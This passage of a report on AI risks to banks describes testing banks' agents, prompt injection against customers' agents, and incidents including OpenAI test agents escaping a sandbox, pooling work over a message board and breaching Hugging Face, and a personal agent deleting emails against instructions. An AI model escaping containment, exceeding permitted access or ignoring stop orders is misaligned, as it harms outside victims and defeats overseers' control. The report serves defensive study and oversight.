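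| Shutdown drill | Stop the agent in the middle of a task and time the result | Staff can stop the agent, and the bank knows how much it could do first |

In the forbidden-action test, it matters whether the model or the payment system stopped the action. If the model refused, a different wording might have worked. Even if the agent made no harmful attempt in 100 tests, the 95% Wilson interval for the true rate of attempts would run up to 3.7%, or up to 0.4% after 1,000 tests with none. If the payment system rejected the action because the agent lacked permission, the wording is irrelevant. Testers can check this by replacing the model with a simple script that always attempts the forbidden action. If the harness stops the script, the safeguard does not depend on the model refusing.

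Limits need to cover totals as well as single payments. Suppose an agent can send up to $500 at a time, makes four payments a minute and keeps working for ten minutes before staff stop it. It could send $20,000 without breaking its limit. A daily limit of $2,000 would cap the loss even if nobody noticed until the evening.

The approval test shows that the approval gate works, but not whether the people who approve requests read them. Deloitte warns that staff who trust an agent too much may rubber-stamp its output, especially when there is a lot of it. A bank can test its reviewers by mixing known bad requests into the queue. If they caught 14 of 20, the detection rate would be 70%, with a 95% confidence interval of 48% to 85%.

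Investigators checking logs should use records that the agent cannot edit and compare them with the payment system's records. The agent's account of what it did is not evidence. A complete log does not prevent harm, but without one the bank may be unable to work out which customers to repay.

Testers running a shutdown drill have to assume that the agent will ignore an order to stop. Krebs on Security's *How AI Assistants are Moving the Security Goalposts* (2026) describes how Summer Yue, a director of AI safety at Meta, told a personal agent called OpenClaw to confirm before acting, but it began deleting her emails anyway. She could not stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer it was on. A bank should therefore be able to cancel an agent's credentials and cut its connections from outside the agent. Testers should also check for payments already in the queue and other processes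 the agent started, which may continue after it is shut down.

### Testing after release

Naresh Raheja, a risk consultant and former official at the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises US national banks, told Reuters that agents can behave in ways after deployment that testing did not reveal. Test results can also become outdated when an agent gets a new model, tool or permission. Deloitte notes that banks that buy agents from outside suppliers often cannot see when the underlying model changes, so the contract should require the supplier to tell them.

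A bank can reduce the damage from surprises by having the agent only propose actions at first, while staff do the real work, and then raising the agent's limits in stages. It can also plant harmless instructions, like the one about the pineapple, in a small share of live documents. If the agent keeps ignoring them, that would show that the defence still works against that kind of text, but not that it would stop cleverer text.

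### What US banks were tightening in November 2026

On 23 November Reuters, citing unnamed sources, reported that several large and mid-sized US banks were tightening controls on their own agents after OpenAI models escaped a test and broke into outside systems, including those of the AI company Hugging Face. The sources said that no bank had so far suffered such an incident.

Banks' measures match most of the tests above. Banks were restricting which systems and credentials agents could use, how long they could run and how much work they could do. They were also keeping passwords and activity records out of agents' reach and isolating test environments from daily operations. They wanted a record of each action and whether a person had approved it. One source concluded that written instructions alone may not stop an agent from taking unwanted actions.

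Banks were also reviewing "kill switches" that disconnect an agent and identify the processes it created. Switching off an agent that screens for financial crime could leave the bank without that check, so banks were testing backup processes for financial crime screening, loan processing and fraud detection.

Researchers were also still studying how to detect when an agent starts using an employee's credentials. An agent that did so could gain the employee's permissions, and its actions could be logged as the employee's.

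Some of these controls already existed, and the banks have published no test results. The report is therefore evidence of what banks worry about, but much weaker evidence that their agents would fail safely.

### Customers' agents and the case for blocking them

A bank cannot run these tests on an assistant that a customer has chosen. Many US banks have responded by blocking or restricting such agents. Gulf News' *Major US banks block AI agents from accessing customer accounts* reports that Morgan Stanley blocks them from its platforms, although the bank said it had seen no rogue agents there. Axios reported that agents had also contacted some banks' customer service centres, so blocking them from a website does not stop them from reaching a bank in other ways.

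The Bank Policy Institute, which represents large US banks, bases its argument on prompt injection. It warned in a blog post, quoted in FedScoop's *Treasury nominee noncommittal on responsibility for rogue AI agents in accounts*, that one successful attack could empty an account and that models' resistance is "not nearly good enough". The benchmarks support the worry about determined attackers but do not measure how often such attacks would happen. Fast payments strengthen the argument because a customer may not notice a mistake until the money has gone.

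Banks can block an agent only if they recognise it. A banking source told Reuters that banks typically spot and block transactions by agents using customers' credentials, according to Gulf News. But Jones Walker's *The Good, The Bad, And The Ugly Of Banking AI* (2026) says that many agents use browsers stripped of identifying information, and some may mimic human typing and clicking. In a survey by the fraud-prevention company Darwinium, 52% of banks could not distinguish good agent traffic from bad, compared with about 40% across industries, American Banker's *As agentic commerce grows, risks abound* reports. Darwinium sells tools for this problem, which is a reason for caution about its figure. Counts of blocked attempts, such as Schwab's 10 to 20 a week, do not measure how many agents got through.

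### The $100,000 transfer

Jones Walker, a law firm, describes an AI agent that changed the password on a customer's account, altered the settings for approving transfers and then sent $100,000 elsewhere, all without the customer's full approval. The firm introduces the case with "One example was cited", just after mentioning articles in American Banker. It names no bank, customer or date.

The same sum appears in Scripps News' *Would you trust AI to control your money?*, which attributes it to T.J. Marlin, chief executive of Guardrail Technologies, a company that builds controls for AI systems. In Marlin's example, a user voluntarily gives an agent their login details. Scripps labels the sum an "Example unauthorized transfer" and does not mention a reset password. The two versions may share an origin, but neither refers to the other or identifies a real victim. Gulf News reported in October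 that there were no confirmed customer losses from the activity Reuters and Axios described.

The transfer is therefore an unverified example, but it is still a useful test scenario because a bank could stop it at the password reset, the change to the transfer settings or the payment. A bank could have a test agent attempt these steps on a dummy account and see which, if any, triggers a call to the customer.

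### The case for verified agents

Supporters of access argue that banks that block AI agents treat a customer's chosen helper as an intruder. David Sacks, a technology investor quoted in Blaze Media's *Banks warn customers* (2026), said that sharing a password with an agent may break a bank's terms but is not a cyberattack. He wants banks to support agents through official connections that let users grant, limit and withdraw access, such as the one between American Express and Meta's Muse. He called read-only access a sensible interim step.

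JPMorgan and Citigroup already let approved services read account data but not move money. Schwab is building connections through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard that links AI applications to outside tools and data. IBTimes UK's *Unauthorized AI Agents Are Already Inside Bank Accounts* notes that Schwab's own permissions would make these connections read-only, because the protocol does not do so automatically. A read-only agent cannot send a payment, but planted text could still lead it to leak the customer's data.

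Payments need safeguards beyond a secure connection. American Express lets cardholders set spending limits and merchant preferences, and gives the AI agent a substitute credential that works only within them, according to Tearsheet's *How American Express is fixing the weak link in agentic commerce*. An executive at BioCatch, a fraud-detection firm, suggested to American Banker that a bank could judge an agent's intent and, if it is good, let the agent spend up to, say, $100.

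Shared standards would help banks recognise agents. Singapore's central bank plans a "Know Your Agent" protocol, according to *Your AI agent could soon manage your money. What could go wrong?* in The Business Times, and Meta is developing one called Poppy that would signal when an agent is acting for a customer. But a verified agent may still misread its instructions or follow planted ones, so banks also need limits, approvals and a way to cut agents off.

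Blocking outside agents also affects competition, because it steers a bank's customers towards its own assistant as well as protecting its deposits. AI companies, in turn, gain users when banks let agents in. Limited access with caps seems better in the long term, because customers can then do openly what some already do by sharing passwords. Until agents resist planted instructions more reliably, though, there is a good case for requiring customers to approve each payment somewhere the agent can't reach. Bank of America's chief executive, Brian Moynihan, has said his bank is working with AI providers to ensure that a person authorises money leaving an account.

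### Who bears the loss

Some US banks have begun changing their terms to make customers responsible for what their AI agents do. From 1 January 2027, JPMorgan's terms will treat everything an agent does as authorised by the customer who gave it access. Citigroup, PNC and Citizens have made similar changes, which apply even if someone hacks the agent, according to TechRadar's *Major US banks crack down on AI agent use by customers*. Citigroup's customers take on no extra liability when they use the bank's own AI tools.

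US law may override these terms. Regulation E, the US rule on consumers' electronic payments, caps a customer's loss at $50 if they report a stolen card or password within two business days of learning of the theft. This cap generally doesn't apply when the customer gave the password to the person who made the transfer, unless the customer had already told the bank to stop accepting that person's instructions. The law behind the rule also bars agreements that waive consumers' rights, so a bank cannot make a transfer authorised just by describing it that way in its terms.

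The rule is hard to apply to agents because it refers to a "person", as Jones Walker points out, and its drafters did not have software in mind. If the agent is the customer's tool, the customer made the transfer. If it resembles a friend who borrowed the card, the customer is probably liable until they warn the bank. If a fraudster hijacked the agent with planted text, the customer could argue that the fraudster made the transfer without permission. Dickinson Bradshaw (2026), another law firm, notes that banks can also be liable for "incorrect" transfers, which might cover an agent's mistake.

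Opinions differ about who should pay. In the Darwinium survey, 39% of fraud and risk leaders named the AI provider, 20% the customer, 14% the merchant and 11% the bank, according to Digital Transactions (2026). Treasury secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September that AI developers should be liable for what they build. Rebekah Jurata, a nominee for a senior Treasury post, later declined to take a position on transfers by rogue agents.

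In April 2024 Michael Hsu, then head of the OCC, suggested dividing losses from AI-assisted fraud evenly among the customer's bank, the receiving bank and the AI platform, which would give each a reason to prevent it (ABA Banking Journal, *OCC's Hsu suggests requiring banks, AI companies to reimburse customers for fraud*, 2024). He was building on a UK rule that makes the two banks share the cost when criminals trick a customer into paying them. The split would be harder to apply to an open-source agent such as OpenClaw, which runs on the customer's own computer and may have no company behind it that could pay.

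American Express has chosen to extend its purchase protection to transactions by AI agents. It can do so more safely than a bank that accepts shared passwords, because the agents have their own credentials and spending limits. When an agent uses the customer's login, the bank has no separate record of the agent's actions to use in a dispute over a loss.

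## What recorded incidents show

Researchers, regulators or banks staged every test described so far. Real incidents are better evidence of whether AI already helps people get past safeguards, and by December 2026 a few had become public in some detail. Two of them, a wave of data thefts in South Korea and a fraud on an Italian private bank, hit financial firms. In a third, during a test, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. This case did not involve a bank but has the fullest published account.

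| Case | AI's part | What failed | What held | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Korean financial firms, September and October 2026 | An agent looked for weaknesses and broke into services | Identity and access checks on secondary systems | Core banking systems, though the attacker apparently avoided them | About 100,000 records by mid-October |
| Fideuram, February 2026 | A cloned voice confirmed a false order | Confirmation of the order | Checks on the transfers soon after they left | €95 million sent, about €36 million still missing |
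| Hugging Face, July 2026 | Models attacked without human direction | OpenAI's isolation of the test and Hugging Face's access controls | Hugging Face's monitoring, after the intruders had spread | Some private data and code |

### The South Korean breaches

On 1 October 2026 Shinhan Bank disclosed that an outsider had got past the identity check on a mobile service for loan brokers. Sports Chosun's *Shinhan Bank chief Jung Sang-hyuk, who championed “internal controls,” faces grilling* (2026) reports that the intruder took names, phone numbers, incomes, loan details and 66 national identity numbers. Other firms soon reported thefts. *AI-driven cyberattacks hit 16 financial firms, expose 100,000 records* (Park, 2026) reports that the Financial Services Commission, South Korea's financial regulator, had counted 16 affected firms by 14 October. They ranged from large banks to cryptocurrency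 businesses.

The Korea Times' *AI-powered attacks on banks expose technological lag in Korea's financial cyber defenses* (2026) describes an attacker repeatedly probing systems that employees, contractors and loan agents use, apparently looking for easy ways in. The attacker probably also tried passwords stolen from other services. At one bank, the attacker got in through a system that supports employees' mobile work.

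The attacker did not go after the banks' core systems, so the case is poor evidence of how well those systems would resist an attack. Two other banks, Woori and NH NongHyup, detected attempts and confirmed no leak, according to The Korea Times' *How AI emerged as new threat in Korea's bank hacking crisis* (2026). It is unclear from the reports whether a particular safeguard stopped the attacker there.

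By mid-October regulators had found no evidence that account or card numbers had leaked. Then Daishin Securities reported the theft of data on 38,490 customers, including encrypted account numbers, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Hacks spread from banks to brokerage, asset manager and crypto exchange*. Nobody has established that the same attacker was responsible.

None of these reports describes money leaving an account as a direct result of the breaches, but the stolen data could help fraudsters. A caller who knows someone's income and loan limit can pose convincingly as their lender and persuade them to approve a payment. Asia Today's *South Korea moves to prevent financial fraud after cyberattacks* reports that in late November officials agreed to offer affected customers a block on new accounts and transfers, and to enter compromised account and card details into fraud filters.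 Any later fraud will be hard to trace to a particular leak, so the full loss may never be known.

The breaches also exposed routine weaknesses. Of 555 financial firms that regulators reviewed, 130 (23%) had deficiencies such as missing software fixes, no round-the-clock monitoring, or gaps in authentication on external systems. The real share may be higher, because the firms rated their own defences, according to Korea JoongAng Daily. The Korea Times' *Banks ramp up cybersecurity budgets for 2027 following hacking spree* (2026) reports that KB Kookmin Bank had 17 dedicated security specialists among 1,673 technology staff and expected to spend only 60% of its 2026 security budget. CBEST testers had found similar weaknesses at large British firms without using AI, as far as the published results show.

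### How much the AI did in South Korea

The best evidence of AI use comes from the attacker's own servers, which CrowdStrike's *Counter Adversary Operations* blog links to a campaign that stole data from South Korean financial firms. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese Hacker Deployed AI in Campaign Against South Korean Banks* (2026), one server ran ARTEX, an open-source agent developed in China for penetration testing. The attacker had also left publicly accessible folders containing ARTEX's configuration files and records of sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

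ARTEX is a harness and needs a separate language model to run. The attacker mainly used DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a Chinese model that is not among the most capable. Claude Code can also run other companies' models, and some of the attacker's sessions used GLM-5.3 and Grok 4.6, so a headline about "Claude tools" does not necessarily mean that a Claude model broke into a bank. The Business Times' *China-based suspect in South Korea bank hacks used AI, Claude tools* (2026) reports that the attacker asked Claude where criminals sell stolen Korean data, which would help with selling the data rather than with the intrusion.

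This makes the case weak evidence about frontier models, but it may be more worrying for banks. A cheaper model with a suitable harness was apparently able to get into several firms' less protected systems, and Anthropic's and OpenAI's model safeguards could not restrict what DeepSeek's model did.

The attacker's identity is much less certain. CrowdStrike has "moderate confidence" that the person speaks Chinese and wants money, but that rating does not cover the name or location. One session contained what looked like the attacker's details, including an age of 26, but the user had first entered a birth date that would make the person 19, according to The Korea Times' *Korea intensifies efforts to track hackers behind bank cyberattacks* (2026). A man who answered a call to a phone number in CrowdStrike's report said he knew nothing about the matter. Police found that most of the 28 internet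 addresses linked to the attacks were used to hide the attacker's tracks. ARTEX's Chinese origin proves little about the attacker because anyone can download it.

It is also unclear how much the agent sped up the attacks. Lim Jong-in, a professor of information security at Korea University, argued that human hackers would have needed weeks or months for a campaign of this size. That is plausible, but criminals have long used ordinary software to try stolen passwords at many firms at once, so speed alone does not prove that AI was responsible.

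A later campaign gives a better idea of the scale agents allow. Between 17 and 29 October, a Chinese-linked group that CrowdStrike calls Vapor Panda used ARTEX against more than 200 organisations worldwide, including some US financial companies. Korea JoongAng Daily's *China-linked hackers target Korean foreign policy organizations using AI tools* reports that a single intrusion attempt used about 1.4 billion input tokens. Aldasoro and colleagues had assumed 100 million for a full attack. At the lowest price in their comparison, the attempt would cost about $700 to $1,400, and probably less for a group that runs the model on its own machines. Adam Meyers of CrowdStrike said that such campaigns mostly speed up existing methods and that organisations with good visibility and round-the-clock monitoring can still detect them.

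### The Fideuram transfers

In February 2026 Paolo Molesini, then chairman of Fideuram, the private-banking arm of Intesa Sanpaolo, received a WhatsApp message that appeared to come from Intesa's chief executive, Carlo Messina, asking for help with an urgent transaction abroad. A caller who sounded like a senior partner at a well-known law firm then confirmed the request. Molesini asked the finance department to make a series of transfers, mostly to accounts in mainland China and Hong Kong (TechRadar, *Italy's top bank hit by an AI messaging scam*).

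AI's role was limited to imitating the lawyer's voice, which cheap tools can do, and nothing in the published accounts suggests that a frontier model was involved. The confirmation failed as a safeguard because it came through a call that the fraudsters controlled. Molesini could have exposed the fraud by calling Messina on a known number. Login checks could not have detected it because the order to the finance department really did come from the chairman.

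Fideuram soon noticed irregularities and alerted banks and authorities in several countries. Gândul's *Fraudă de 95 de milioane de euro cu inteligență artificială* reports that China, Portugal and Italy worked together to recover about €53 million (56%) of the €95 million. About €36 million disappeared through a chain of foreign accounts and into cryptocurrencies. That leaves roughly €6 million unexplained, some of which may be rounding. Headlines that put the cost at nearly €100 million don't subtract the recovered money.

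These details, including the claim that AI produced the voice, come from two unnamed people who spoke to Reuters seven months later for *AI messaging scam costs Italy's top bank Intesa millions, sources say* (2026). They are therefore less certain than the precise sums make them seem. Milan prosecutors are investigating a foreign national who lives outside Europe, and the sources said that neither Molesini nor any other Fideuram executive is under investigation. Molesini resigned in March, citing personal reasons.

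### OpenAI's models at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing several of its models on *ExploitGym*, the set of 898 hacking tasks described earlier. It had left out many of the safeguards it applies to its public products. Each agent was supposed to work alone on an isolated computer without internet access. But the agents could reach an internal service that supplied software packages, and they found flaws in it that let them leave one another messages and connect to the internet.

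OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the activity to an unreleased research model. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and these accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their improvised message board. The agents looked for answers elsewhere, including on Hugging Face. Redwood Research, one of two outside groups that studied the case, counted about 1,200 agents that sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents attacked Hugging Face.

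The agents combined publicly exposed login credentials with previously unknown software flaws. Between 11 and 13 July they ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's working machines and downloaded four private code repositories, according to *OpenAI calls Hugging Face cyber breach ‘warning shot’ over autonomous AI agents* (Avcioglu, 2026).

OpenAI missed several chances to stop the agents. In late May, an internal team saw agents using the message board and reaching the internet. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, but staff on call decided the evaluation could continue. In early July, OpenAI rebuilt the package service after an outage and restarted the tests without understanding what the agents had been doing. OpenAI was not using its software for monitoring models' written reasoning on these tests.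 It says the current version would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. However, OpenAI improved the software knowing what had happened, so this is weaker evidence than a test on an unfamiliar incident would be.

Software that uses language models to sort security alerts flagged the intrusion at Hugging Face, but by then the agents had spread through several groups of machines over a weekend. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no sign of tampering with public models or datasets. The incident is useful evidence about detection because AISI's Zero Energy range had no security team. It also supports the worry that a weekend attack can go far before anyone responds.

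When Hugging Face staff tried to analyse the attack with commercial frontier models, the developers' safeguards blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. The staff switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, which they ran on their own machines. A bank could face the same problem, so if it plans to investigate incidents with AI, it should check in advance that its chosen model will accept such material.

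The incident gives little idea of how often agents in ordinary use, including banks' own, would break out. In a later experiment, OpenAI found that its usual harness and instructions for ChatGPT could make a model more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure during *ExploitGym*. The incident does show that agents can get around a network restriction that testers had checked, and that separate agents may pool their work without being told to. Some US banks have since tightened controls on their own agents.

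This account is better established than the others because the developer and the victim each published one and outside researchers examined the records. But OpenAI limited the scope of the researchers' review. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research looked only at events between 7 and 13 July. The review therefore did not cover the warnings in May and June, or the following week, when agents gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters.

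### Other escapes from tests

Metz explains in *AI models breached Hugging Face's system during capability test* that the sandbox escape mentioned earlier began when a researcher urged an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to get out and send a message. The model exceeded that assignment by gaining broad access to the internet.

Models have also broken into systems outside formal hacking tests. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Police open formal AI bank hack probe* reports that in June an OpenAI agent got around blocks on an Australian health statistics portal and opened files that were not public. The prime minister said no personal information was believed to be involved.

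The victims named in these cases are not banks. The cases matter to banks mainly as evidence that an agent may treat a restriction as an obstacle to its task, even when it has no criminal user. They support the recommendation from the tests of banks' agents to enforce limits outside the model. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* reaches a similar conclusion about Hugging Face, and recommends least privilege, short-lived credentials and close monitoring of automated accounts.

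### A comparison from Mexico

The Israeli security firm Gambit Security reported in February 2026 that a hacker had used Claude to help break into Mexican government agencies, starting in December 2025. The firm said the hacker took about 150 gigabytes of data, including tax and voter records. Claude at first warned the hacker about the requests but later complied, so the model's safeguard delayed the attack but did not prevent it. Anthropic then banned the accounts. Some of the agencies denied being breached.

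Gambit's analysis suggested that ordinary controls, such as installing software fixes, changing exposed passwords and separating networks, could have stopped much of the attack. The same is probably true of South Korea, where regulators found missing fixes and weak authentication. It is less true of Hugging Face, where the agents used flaws that nobody had yet fixed, although better limits on what each credential could open would have slowed them. Software fixes would have made no difference at Fideuram.

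### Official counts in autumn 2026

Several authorities reported a sharp rise in attacks in autumn 2026, but their figures give little information about banks specifically. According to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026), the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents, but did not describe them as a new kind of attack. It expected good security practice to prevent nearly all of the attacks it had seen.

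Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026) reports that Japan's privacy regulator was notified of 830 breaches through unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in spring. That is at least seven times the earlier daily rate. Many of the breaches may have involved AI, but the total covers all kinds of organisation and is not limited to AI attacks.

On 5 December the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had targeted critical infrastructure around the world since at least October, according to Newsweek's *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks* (2026). US policy counts financial services as critical infrastructure, but the warning is not a count of attacks on banks.

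The South Korean regulator's count of 16 firms is the clearest official figure for finance, though AI use is suspected and not proven at each firm. CrowdStrike (2026) reports that intrusions at financial institutions in which a person actively operated the attack rose 43% over two years, but it does not attribute the rise to AI. A broader IBM study, which Korea JoongAng Daily cites, found AI involved in one in four malicious data breaches at 602 organisations. "Involved" can mean anything from a better-written phishing message to an agent that carries out the whole attack.

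### What the record leaves out

Investigators usually learn that an attacker used AI only if the attacker leaves traces. In the South Korean case, they had the contents of open folders on the attacker's server. A more careful attacker would have left no traces, and the case might have been recorded as an ordinary hack. Other attacks are never recorded because the firm doesn't notice them, or notices and stays silent. Requiring firms to notify regulators makes silence less common but doesn't help firms notice attacks.

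Firms that notice a breach may still need time to measure the damage. Daishin saw signs of abnormal access on 17 October and confirmed the leak nine days later, after examining more than 60,000 signals. KB Kookmin first reported 119 affected customers. The figure later rose to 2,210, which includes employees as well as customers, according to Sports Chosun.

A victim can investigate an attack well and still attribute it wrongly or not at all. Hugging Face disclosed its intrusion on 16 July without knowing which model was behind it. OpenAI had the records that connected the attack to its own test, and announced the link on 21 July. A bank attacked by criminals could not expect them to come forward.

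The lack of data on failed attempts is the largest obstacle to estimating a success rate. By mid-October the Korean reports had named 16 firms that lost data and two that detected attempts without a confirmed leak. Dividing 16 by 18 gives 89%, but this is not an attack success rate, because nobody knows how many firms the attacker tried and gave up on. Anthropic reported in 2025 that hackers had used Claude Code against about 30 organisations, including financial institutions, and that only a few attempts succeeded. The headline of Fox Business' *Chinese hackers weaponize Anthropic's AI in first autonomous cyberattack targeting global organizations* (2025) refers only to "targeting", but according to the line beneath it, the model infiltrated 30 organisations.

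None of these incidents shows what the same attacker would have achieved without AI. Impostors were persuading finance staff to send money long before voice cloning, so a skilled mimic might have deceived Molesini too. Without AI, the South Korean thefts might have happened more slowly, at fewer firms, or not at all. To measure the difference, testers would have to give people of similar skill the same target and the same amount of time, and give only half of them an AI agent. A bank's red team could run that experiment.

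## Reporting the results to supervisors

A bank that ran its own AI trial might never have to report the result. In the EU and the UK, supervisors receive documents from formal live tests, and banks must report serious incidents within hours or days. Such a trial usually falls under neither requirement, so supervisors learn about it mainly by asking banks, which they began to do in 2026.

### Documents from a live test

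Under DORA, the authority that oversees a threat-led penetration test also receives its results. The Commission's technical standards for these tests set a deadline for each document.

| Document | Who sends it | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Project outline and contacts | Firm | Three months after the authority's notice |
| Scope of the test | Firm | Six months after the notice |
| Red team's report | Testers, through the control team | Four weeks after the attack ends |
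| Defenders' report | Defenders, through the control team | Ten weeks after the attack ends |
| Summary of findings and repair plan | Firm | Eight weeks after the authority confirms that both reports are complete |

The authority therefore sees both sides' accounts as well as the firm's summary. It then issues an attestation that the test followed the rules, so that authorities in other EU countries can recognise the test. The attestation covers only the procedure, so a firm can still receive one even if its testers reached every flag.

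CBEST is part of ordinary supervision and has no legal deadlines. The firm agrees a timetable with the regulator that asked for the test, then sends it the findings and a repair plan. Supervisors then monitor the repairs.

These procedures do not cover a bank that searches its own code with a frontier model. But UK firms have a broader duty to tell regulators anything the regulators would reasonably expect to know. That probably includes a trial in which an agent got into the live payment system, but it is much less clear that it includes 40 moderate flaws found in an isolated copy.

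### Notifying an incident

Deadlines for reporting incidents are much shorter. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/301* (2025) requires a bank to file three reports on each major incident that affects its technology.

| Report | Deadline | Main contents |
|---|---|---|
| Initial notification | Within 4 hours of classifying the incident as major, and within 24 hours of becoming aware of it | What happened, how the bank discovered it, which countries it affects |
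| Intermediate report | Within 72 hours of the initial notification | The attacker's techniques, the services and systems affected, temporary measures |
| Final report | Within one month of the latest intermediate report | Root cause, repair, costs, losses and money recovered |

Banks send these reports to their national authority, which forwards them to the ECB if the ECB supervises the bank directly. When a deadline falls on a weekend, some smaller firms can wait until noon on the next working day, but banks cannot do so for the first two reports.

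Suppose a bank notices an intruder at 10 p.m. on Friday and classifies the incident as major at 2 a.m. on Saturday. It must notify the authority by 6 a.m. If it doesn't classify the incident as major until 9 a.m. on Monday, the deadline moves to 1 p.m. that day. The 24-hour limit therefore depends on how quickly the bank classifies the incident as major.

Even a prompt notification would rarely help stop the attack it describes, because an attack as fast as the quickest Zero Energy run could end before the first notification arrived. Early notice is more useful for warning other banks.

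Incident reports must include the attacker's techniques "where applicable", but the requirements don't specifically cover whether the attacker used AI. A supervisor counting AI-driven incidents would therefore have to rely on what each bank chose to mention. Firms may also voluntarily notify supervisors of a significant cyber threat that has not yet caused an incident, including its possible impact on customers and other firms. This might suit a bank whose AI trial uncovered a flaw that attackers were likely to use.

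The US rule is simpler. The Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures bank deposits, adopted it in 2021. A bank has 36 hours to notify its main federal regulator after it determines that an incident has seriously disrupted its operations or is reasonably likely to do so. The rule doesn't require a set form or follow-up reports. The 36 hours start when the bank makes that determination, so a bank that took two days to decide could notify its regulator three and a half days after the first alarm.

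European firms may have to report one breach under several laws. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the digital legislative framework* describes a Commission proposal for a single entry point where firms would "report once, share many" under DORA, data protection law and general cybersecurity law. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced member states' position on the proposal on 21 October. According to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*, they want an entry point in each country instead of one for the whole EU. Negotiations cannot start until the European Parliament agrees its own position, so the current duties still apply.

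### Few major attacks among the reports

Incident reports have been fairly reassuring so far. A law firm's briefing on Mondaq notes that in June 2026 the EU's three financial supervisory authorities (the ESAs) found relatively few cybersecurity incidents among the major incidents that firms had reported under DORA. CNA's *Outsourcing is a bigger risk than scams for euro zone banks* reports a similar ECB finding for euro-area banks. Between the start of 2025 and September 2026, malicious actions made up a relatively small share of major cyber incidents, and most of them had little impact.

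Yet the ECB's Claudia Buch told the European Parliament on 1 December that attacks on euro-area banks had increased markedly in speed and intensity over the past year (Canepa and Lauer (2026), *EZB-Aufseherin Buch warnt vor späteren Folgen des Iran-Kriegs für Banken*). Both can be true, because a bank that repels an attack usually has no major incident to report. Incident reports show how much damage banks have found, but supervisors need test results to know how often attacks fail.

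### The ECB's request for plans

On 7 July 2026 the ECB wrote to the chief executives of the banks it supervises directly. *ECB tells banks* (Pape, 2026) reports that the recipients included the European units of JPMorgan Chase, Goldman Sachs, Citigroup and Morgan Stanley. In the letter, *Addressing AI-enabled cybersecurity threats*, Buch (2026) told each bank to assess the new threat and submit an action plan by 31 October, with named responsibilities, resources and dates.

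The plans had to cover six areas:

- protecting systems that outsiders can reach, including software from suppliers
- finding and fixing flaws faster
- improving monitoring and detection, with AI tools where appropriate
- checking budgets, staff training and suppliers' readiness
- separating networks, limiting access and replacing old technology
- preparing for recovery, crisis management and the exchange of information with other banks

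Each plan went to the Joint Supervisory Team of ECB and national officials that oversees the bank. The team will discuss the plan with the bank and monitor its progress. The ECB also promised to compare all the plans and share its conclusions with the banks. To free up staff for this work, it postponed its annual questionnaire on technology risk from September to February 2027 and offered to consider adjusting inspections case by case.

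In the letter, Buch asked banks for plans. She suggested running exercises based on fast, large-scale attacks and using AI tools to scan for flaws, but did not ask for test results, such as how often an attack succeeded. A bank could therefore submit a thorough plan without having tested any safeguard against a frontier model. She also urged banks to fix weaknesses that supervisors had already found, including in a 2024 stress test of cyber resilience. Fixing these may do more good in the short term than writing a new plan, since testers keep finding the same basic weaknesses.

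The ECB had received the responses by early November, according to newmoney's *Τράπεζες*. On 9 November it told euro-area finance ministers in its *Written overview for the exchange of views* (2026) that it was assessing the responses. On 1 December Buch still described sharing good practice as a later step.

Banks may already need to revise their plans. They submitted them before AISI published its Zero Energy results on 1 December, so a plan that relied on models being unable to take over a carefully configured network would have been out of date within weeks. Inspections should give better evidence of whether banks do what they promised. Europa Press reports that the ECB's priorities for 2027 to 2029 include on-site inspections of cybersecurity and outside suppliers.

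БНТ's *ЕЦБ призовава банките да ускорят мерките за киберсигурност*, citing the Financial Times, reported on 4 December that the ECB was preparing another request, a letter asking banks to upgrade their encryption faster and report on their progress. A European Banking Authority survey of 85 EU banks had found that only 8% had a roadmap for encryption that quantum computers could not break. The survey could produce that figure because every bank answered the same question. Action plans written in each bank's own format are much harder to combine into one figure.

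### British and American requests

The Bank of England prefers to work with banks informally. UK authorities do not plan new requirements, according to a Reuters report in Khaleej Times, *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026). They are encouraging the largest banks to consider "bare metal" recovery, a system entirely separate from a bank's main technology that can take over if attackers compromise the main one. They are also asking banks to install fixes faster and use frontier AI to search for flaws. One source said banks were doing a good job so far.

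In the US, the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the FDIC have been questioning banks of all sizes, in writing and in conversation, mainly about AI agents. They have asked what limits banks place on agents, who approves and monitors the agents' actions, and whether staff can trace an agent's decisions and shut it down. They have also asked whether banks use AI developed in China. The agencies are still gathering information and have not told banks what to do.

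These accounts come from unnamed sources, and the Bank of England and the US agencies declined to comment. The ECB's approach is easier to judge because it published its letter.

| | ECB | Bank of England | US agencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it asks for | A written action plan | Work on recovery, AI searches and faster fixes | Answers to written and spoken questions |
| Deadline | 31 October 2026 | None reported | None reported |
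| Main concern | Repairs, detection and suppliers | Recovery after a serious attack | Control over banks' own agents |

A bank can answer the American questions by describing its policies or by showing test results, and the difference matters.

| Question | Answer from a policy | Answer from a test |
|---|---|---|
| What stops an agent exceeding its limits? | Its instructions forbid it | The payment system refused every request above the limit, even from a script that ignored instructions |
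| Do people approve important actions? | Staff review them | Reviewers caught 14 of 20 bad requests that testers had planted |
| Can the bank trace what an agent did? | It keeps logs | Investigators reconstructed a session from the logs alone |
| Can staff stop an agent? | There is a kill switch | Staff stopped it in four minutes, and two queued payments still went through |

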